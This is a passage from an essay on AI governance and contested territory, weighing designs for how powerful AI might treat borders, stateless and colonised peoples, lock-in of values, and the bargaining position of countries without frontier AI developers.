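*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what other countries might do if they thought the United States was about to build AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. Some might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest note that experts differ widely on how likely this is, and that the other countries might be unsure whether such an advantage is possible or how America would use it. The paper is about threats to survival, but threats to territory could create a similar motive. A government that expected an AI to give away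 a third of its land would have a reason to sabotage the project or start a war before the AI was finished.

American promises of restraint would be hard to believe, because a government that meant to exploit its advantage would make the same promises, and a sincere government might change its mind once it had the power. Patell and Guest suggest several measures that might together make such promises credible. One is for American developers to write respect for state sovereignty into their model specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A more ambitious one is for each AI to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same rule. They warn that this would be technically very hard, and that anyone who could make respect for sovereignty permanent could also make a bad principle permanent.

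Respecting state sovereignty might be a bad principle for peoples without a state. A rule that protects Morocco from an American AI might reassure Morocco but give the Sahrawis nothing. If the rule were permanent, a promise not to conquer anyone would become a guarantee for earlier conquests. It would be safer to promise only that the AI will not help anyone change a border by force, which gives governments most of the reassurance they need and still lets people challenge borders peacefully.

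### Five ways to design the target

The table compares five designs. Some of them could work together.

| Design | What it could repair | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| An equal base of everyone alive | The exclusion of stateless and divided peoples | Small peoples have almost no weight |
| Added weight for wronged peoples | Some of the influence lost through killing and expulsion | Permanent inequality and disputes over membership |
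| A base that expires and needs renewal | The permanence of the first choice | Those in power renew it for ever |
| A standing procedure for boundary claims | The lack of any peaceful way to reopen a case | Endless claims and insecurity |
| An AI barred from territorial questions | Nothing directly, but it leaves the decision to people | It protects whoever already holds the land |

**A worldwide base** would give Indigenous Australians, who are 3.8% of Australia's population, about 0.01% of the total weight. Other Australians would have about 0.3%, and people with no stake in Australian land would have more than 99%. This could help Indigenous Australians, because outsiders have less to lose if the land is returned and a large majority of humanity lives in countries that were once colonies. It could also hurt them, because outsiders might know little about the dispute and prefer whatever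 was simplest.

**Added weight** would have to be very large to change many results by itself. If Indigenous Australians counted twice in an Australian base, their share would rise from 3.8% to about 7.3%. For their share to reach half, each would have to count about 25 times as much as a non-Indigenous Australian. Few people would accept that. Reserved powers could protect a small people without giving anyone extra votes.

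**An expiring base** applies a broader proposal from Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), where MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson's principle would free people from old conquerors' arrangements, but it could also cancel the claims of the conquerors' victims. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped bring other countries in.

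If nobody agrees on a new base and the old one stays in force, those it favours can keep it by refusing every alternative, as can happen with New Caledonia's roll. If the AI loses its authority instead, there may be nothing to keep the peace. It might be better for the AI to keep preventing violence but lose its power to make any other lasting decision. Expiry also gives little protection if the people in charge use each term to secure the next. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are safe for 10 years use the time to make themselves safe for another 20, and then for another 40.

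**A standing procedure** seems the most promising of the five, because it is the only one that gives a wronged people somewhere to bring its case. It also fits Finnveden and colleagues' suggestion that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. People could make the procedure's decisions, while an AI carried them out and enforced the ban on conquest. To avoid constant insecurity, the procedure could protect people's homes whatever happened to the border, and limit how often anyone could bring the same claim. Northern Ireland's law, for example, requires at least seven years between votes on unification.

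Someone would have to choose the judges and decide which groups could bring a claim, so the boundary problem would come back. But this would be a smaller problem than choosing a demos once and for all, because a later panel could correct a bad ruling. It would help if most of the judges came from countries with no interest in the case and the claimant could choose some of the rest. The greatest danger is that a powerful state would reject the procedure once it lost a case.

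Barring the AI from territorial questions is appealing because it avoids giving a machine the power to redraw borders. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* supports similar modesty. It argues that the builders of advanced AI should make the world safe from destruction and then hand the larger questions back to some healthy process, without locking in the moral opinions of a company, government or nation. It asks readers to imagine the Romans fixing their own morals forever.

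But an AI barred only from redrawing borders would not be neutral. If it polices a disputed province, manages its farms and designs the weapons that defend it, it is helping whoever controls the province, even if it refuses to say whose province it is. A neutral AI would have to refuse this work as well, and governments in control of disputed land would be unlikely to accept one. Handing border questions back to people also means choosing which people decide. If existing governments decide, the bar protects the borders they already have.

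### States without frontier AI

All five designs assume that whoever builds the AI would consult the rest of the world. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), the policy researcher Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier AI developer. Many are former colonies, and foreigners could again decide their future.

Leicht is mainly concerned with wealth and power. American companies and officials have reasons to limit access to the best models, including misuse, copying by rivals and a shortage of computing power. When Anthropic gave a few organisations early access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list included no firm or government outside the United States. Later the American government used export controls in a dispute with the company, and Leicht says this effectively cut off global access to another leading model. If delays like these add up, countries on the periphery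 might still grow richer but would lose their bargaining power and "wouldn't get a say" in what happened at the centre.

For a people with an old claim, this would remove much of the outside pressure described in step 3. Former colonies in the UN General Assembly have often spoken up for the rights of colonised peoples, but their votes would matter much less if the countries with powerful AI no longer needed their trade, soldiers or goodwill. MacAskill argues that a project which controlled superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government, with its governing board as the final authority. The board's values, and the people it had to answer to, could then matter more than any General Assembly vote.

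Former colonies differ too much to predict from that status alone who would lose most. South Korea and Taiwan were once Japanese colonies, and both now make essential parts of the world's AI chips, as do Japan and the Netherlands. MacAskill thinks such places could have substantial bargaining power in the early stages of a rapid advance in AI. Leicht distinguishes "middle powers", which have advanced economies and strategic assets to trade, from poorer countries, which usually have fewer options. Most African states are in the poorer group.

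One answer is to build the AI internationally. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* compares its preferred project, run by a smaller group of countries, with one led by the United Nations. It describes the smaller project as more feasible and less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less legitimate. Legitimacy matters a great deal here because a group of rich countries would include several of the old empires and few of the countries they ruled. A UN project would include nearly every state, but the Sahrawis and the Haudenosaunee would still need separate representation.

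An easier answer is to make agreements now, while every country still has something to offer. A poorer state might give its support or its data in return for a guaranteed share of later wealth and a vote on what the AI should aim for. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warns that many such deals would not be possible by default. Ordinary contracts over future income typically aren't enforceable under common law, the legal status of agreements over future influence is unclear, and the major powers would need better diplomatic arrangements for sharing resources.

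AI might eventually make such promises enforceable. MacAskill describes treaties under which two countries would build all their military and police AIs to obey the agreed terms, and each could inspect the other's systems. This would work best between countries that both have advanced AI, and they could use it to divide the world's resources between themselves without asking anyone else. A country with no AI would have to rely on the stronger side to build the terms into its systems and allow inspections. The weaker country would do best to insist on both before the AI is finished, because it may have little to bargain with afterwards.
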